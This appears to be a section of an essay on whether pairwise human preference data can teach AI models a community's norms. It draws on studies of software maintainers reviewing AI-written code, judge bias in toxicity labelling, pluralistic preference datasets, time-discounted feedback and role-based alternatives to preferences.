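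### What software maintainers refuse

Open-source software allows a more practical test, because AI systems now propose changes to real projects, and maintainers decide which ones to merge into the shared code. Automated tests show whether a change works, but maintainers also care whether it fits the project's conventions, many of which are unwritten.

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR did not tell them who had written each change. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests.

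Maintainers refused changes for three main reasons: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Only poor quality, which includes bad style and ignoring the project's standards, clearly concerns shared norms. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after comments. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, so some part of its development helped it meet maintainers' standards, but we can't tell from METR's data which part.

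To make its adjustment, METR gave maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they still judged the changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have agreed on most of the standard and differed over the final details. A learner trained on one maintainer's choices would pick up some of that maintainer's habits along with the project's norms.

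The original decisions also followed discussions that the reviewers did not have. OpenAI notes that changes to open-source code often follow long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the problem description, the tests and the merged code don't always match. A single verdict on the final version leaves out the conversation in which the contributor learned what the maintainers wanted.

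### Writing the maintainers' standards down

In *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, describe an attempt to put these standards into words. More than 20 experienced open-source developers created 150 tasks from projects they maintain and wrote criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria are "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. The developers then tested their criteria by writing bad solutions that might pass and unusual good solutions that might be wrongly rejected. They spent more than 40 hours on each task.

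In one task that shows what the criteria capture, a project wanted a new function that adds the word "warning" to a message and sends it to the error output. For a warning several lines long, the maintainer required the new function to handle the whole message. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line and an older command for the rest. Both versions print the same text today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, only the first line of Claude's warning will go to the new place.

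A maintainer who compared the two versions would choose the first, but a learner might conclude from that choice that maintainers prefer fewer commands. One sentence about future changes would correct that mistake. Similarly, models trained to choose between paragraphs did better on unfamiliar material when they also learned from explanations.

In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* made the benchmark's tasks larger and its criteria stricter. It tests whether models respect unstated constraints, such as fixing the same bug in a second place where the user hasn't noticed it. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026). These scores show that models still miss much of what maintainers expect, but the benchmark is recent and difficult by design,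 so the scores don't show that models can't learn it.

In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviews found subtle flaws. What a community accepted is therefore an imperfect guide to the standards its members would defend after a closer look.

The maintainers were able to write criteria, which suggests that much of their knowledge was relational, meaning that they could state it but normally had no reason to spend a week doing so. Their criteria cover particular tasks and do not give a general rule for good code. Neither METR nor Cognition trained a model on maintainers' pairwise choices, so it is unknown how much of the gap training on such choices would close.

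### Judges from outside the community

It can be hard to find enough judges who know a community's norms. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), METR staff judged whether AI-written code changes were good enough to merge, considering factors such as test coverage and documentation. A later METR study used project maintainers, because they know what their projects accept. But METR found only four, and most companies that buy preference data need many more judges.

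Judges who don't belong to a community may apply their own norms to it. "The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection" (Sap et al., 2019) examined collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. Features of African American English were associated with toxicity labels, and models trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets in that dialect as offensive as they were other tweets. The study used labels rather than pairwise choices, but a judge who misunderstands a remark will also misjudge it in a pair.

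One remedy is to tell judges more about the context. People were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them it was probably in African American English. This is easy to do, but it works only if the developer knows what context the judges are missing.

Another remedy is to recruit judges from the community concerned. For "Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?" (2022), Goyal and colleagues recruited separate groups of African American judges, LGBTQ judges and judges who were neither. The groups' ratings of comments about these identities differed significantly, and the researchers trained a separate model on each group's ratings. Group membership therefore affects the data, but the differences don't establish which group's ratings are right, and members of one community can disagree among themselves.

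Feedback can also shift a model towards the views of groups its developer never meant to favour. In "Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" (2023), Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with American opinion polls and found that OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans than its earlier models were. They could not determine whether this came from the judges, the judges' instructions or something else in the training.

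### Groups that disagree

Recruiting judges from many communities creates a different problem, because pooling their choices can produce a ranking that none of them holds, as it did for the tea drinkers and soup eaters. In "Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture", which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) found a problem that arises before pooling, because judges can't reveal that they disagree if all the answers they see reflect the same values.

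The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her elderly parents. If every answer tells her to follow her ambitions, a judge who puts family duty first can choose only the best-written one. Because of this coverage problem, the judge's choice looks like everyone else's, and a developer may wrongly conclude that people agree.

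To address this, Zhang and colleagues deliberately produce answers that differ in their values, for instance by asking a model to write a varied set at once instead of sampling each answer separately. In their tests, training methods learned the differences between people's preferences significantly better from these sets. They then used this approach to collect almost 200,000 comparisons from the five countries and published them with information about the judges.

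A developer with this information can keep groups separate but still has to decide which group's standard to apply. Country is also a crude proxy for community, since a Brazilian nurse may share more norms about patients with an Indian nurse than with a Brazilian banker.

"Jury Learning" (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes a way to make explicit whose judgments count. Its system predicts how each individual judge would label an item, and the developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men or a majority of people from the group under discussion. The system then reports the jury's predicted verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The method at least requires someone to choose the jury openly, whereas in a standard reward model the choice is implicit and depends on who supplied the most data.

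### Norms that change after collection

Even when the right people judge, their choices become outdated, as journals' past decisions did for the models trained on them. Choices about manners may become outdated sooner, because manners can change faster than journals do.

The simplest remedy is to keep collecting comparisons and give old ones less weight. Son and colleagues developed a version of this for DPO in "Right Now, Wrong Then" (2024). If γ is a number slightly below 1, a choice made t months ago counts as

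weight = γ^t

With γ = 0.9, a choice counts for 28% of its original weight after a year and 8% after two years. In experiments where preferences shifted, this method did better than ones that ignored the date of each choice, and it did about as well as them where preferences stayed the same. But the shifts were artificial, made for example by switching from one reward model to another, so real norms may be harder to track.

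Forgetting also limits how much data the learner can use. With γ = 0.9, the weights of all past months add up to no more than 10, so the learner never has more than the equivalent of ten months' data, however long the developer collects it. That may be too little for a fine distinction that takes many comparisons to learn. Most norms don't change in ten months, but the learner can't predict which ones will.

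AI systems may cause some of the change. METR notes that maintainers' standards could shift substantially as AI agents write and review more code. Maintainers might stop caring about readability if only machines read the code, or care more because they have to check so much of it. Collins fears that people more generally will gradually adopt the norms of the machines they talk to. New comparisons would then show close agreement between people and the model, but not which had moved towards the other.

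### Roles in place of preferences

Some researchers think better data won't be enough, because preferences are the wrong target. In "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. People often construct a preference by weighing several values, which sometimes have no common scale. The authors also doubt that combining the preferences of people who disagree gives an AI system a sensible goal. They propose that a system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

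A tired student, for example, may prefer a tutor who supplies the answers, but a good tutor offers hints. A model that learns the student's preferences will become a worse tutor, because tutoring well sometimes means disappointing the student.

Leibo and colleagues (2024) reach a similar position from a theory of norms in "A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence". They suggest that people mostly act by asking what someone like them would do in a situation like this one. Communities maintain the resulting conventions through approval and disapproval. The same joke may be fine from a comedian and shocking from a surgeon, so a single score for a joke's quality would be of little use.

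If this theory is right, pairwise feedback lacks much of what makes disapproval instructive. A colleague who winces at a joke heard it told, knew the people involved and had to deal with the consequences, while a paid judge compares two jokes on a screen and has no stake in the outcome. The judge may know the norm well but have too little information to tell which role and situation apply.

One reply is that comparisons can already convey role norms if developers ask the right question. Developers often instruct judges to choose the more helpful or less harmful answer, which is closer to asking what a good assistant would say than what the judge likes. A company that makes tutoring software could recruit teachers and ask which reply a good tutor would give. Much of the objection then applies to how people interpret preference data and who supplies it, and less to the use of pairs.

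A more serious objection is that existing roles can be unjust. For a long time, the accepted standard for a good secretary included putting up with the boss's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that they want standards that everyone concerned could agree to, not whatever custom requires. But negotiations favour people who can attend and argue well. Conitzer and colleagues keep individual preferences at the centre in "Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" (2024), arguing that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Voting at least counts people who can't explain their objections, though majorities can outvote those with the most at stake.

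Negotiated standards also have to be put into words, and the maintainers needed 40 hours per task to articulate theirs. Teachers, parents and pupils might agree that a tutor should give hints before answers. They probably wouldn't specify how many hints to give a child who is close to tears, but an experienced teacher could read two replies and pick the better one.
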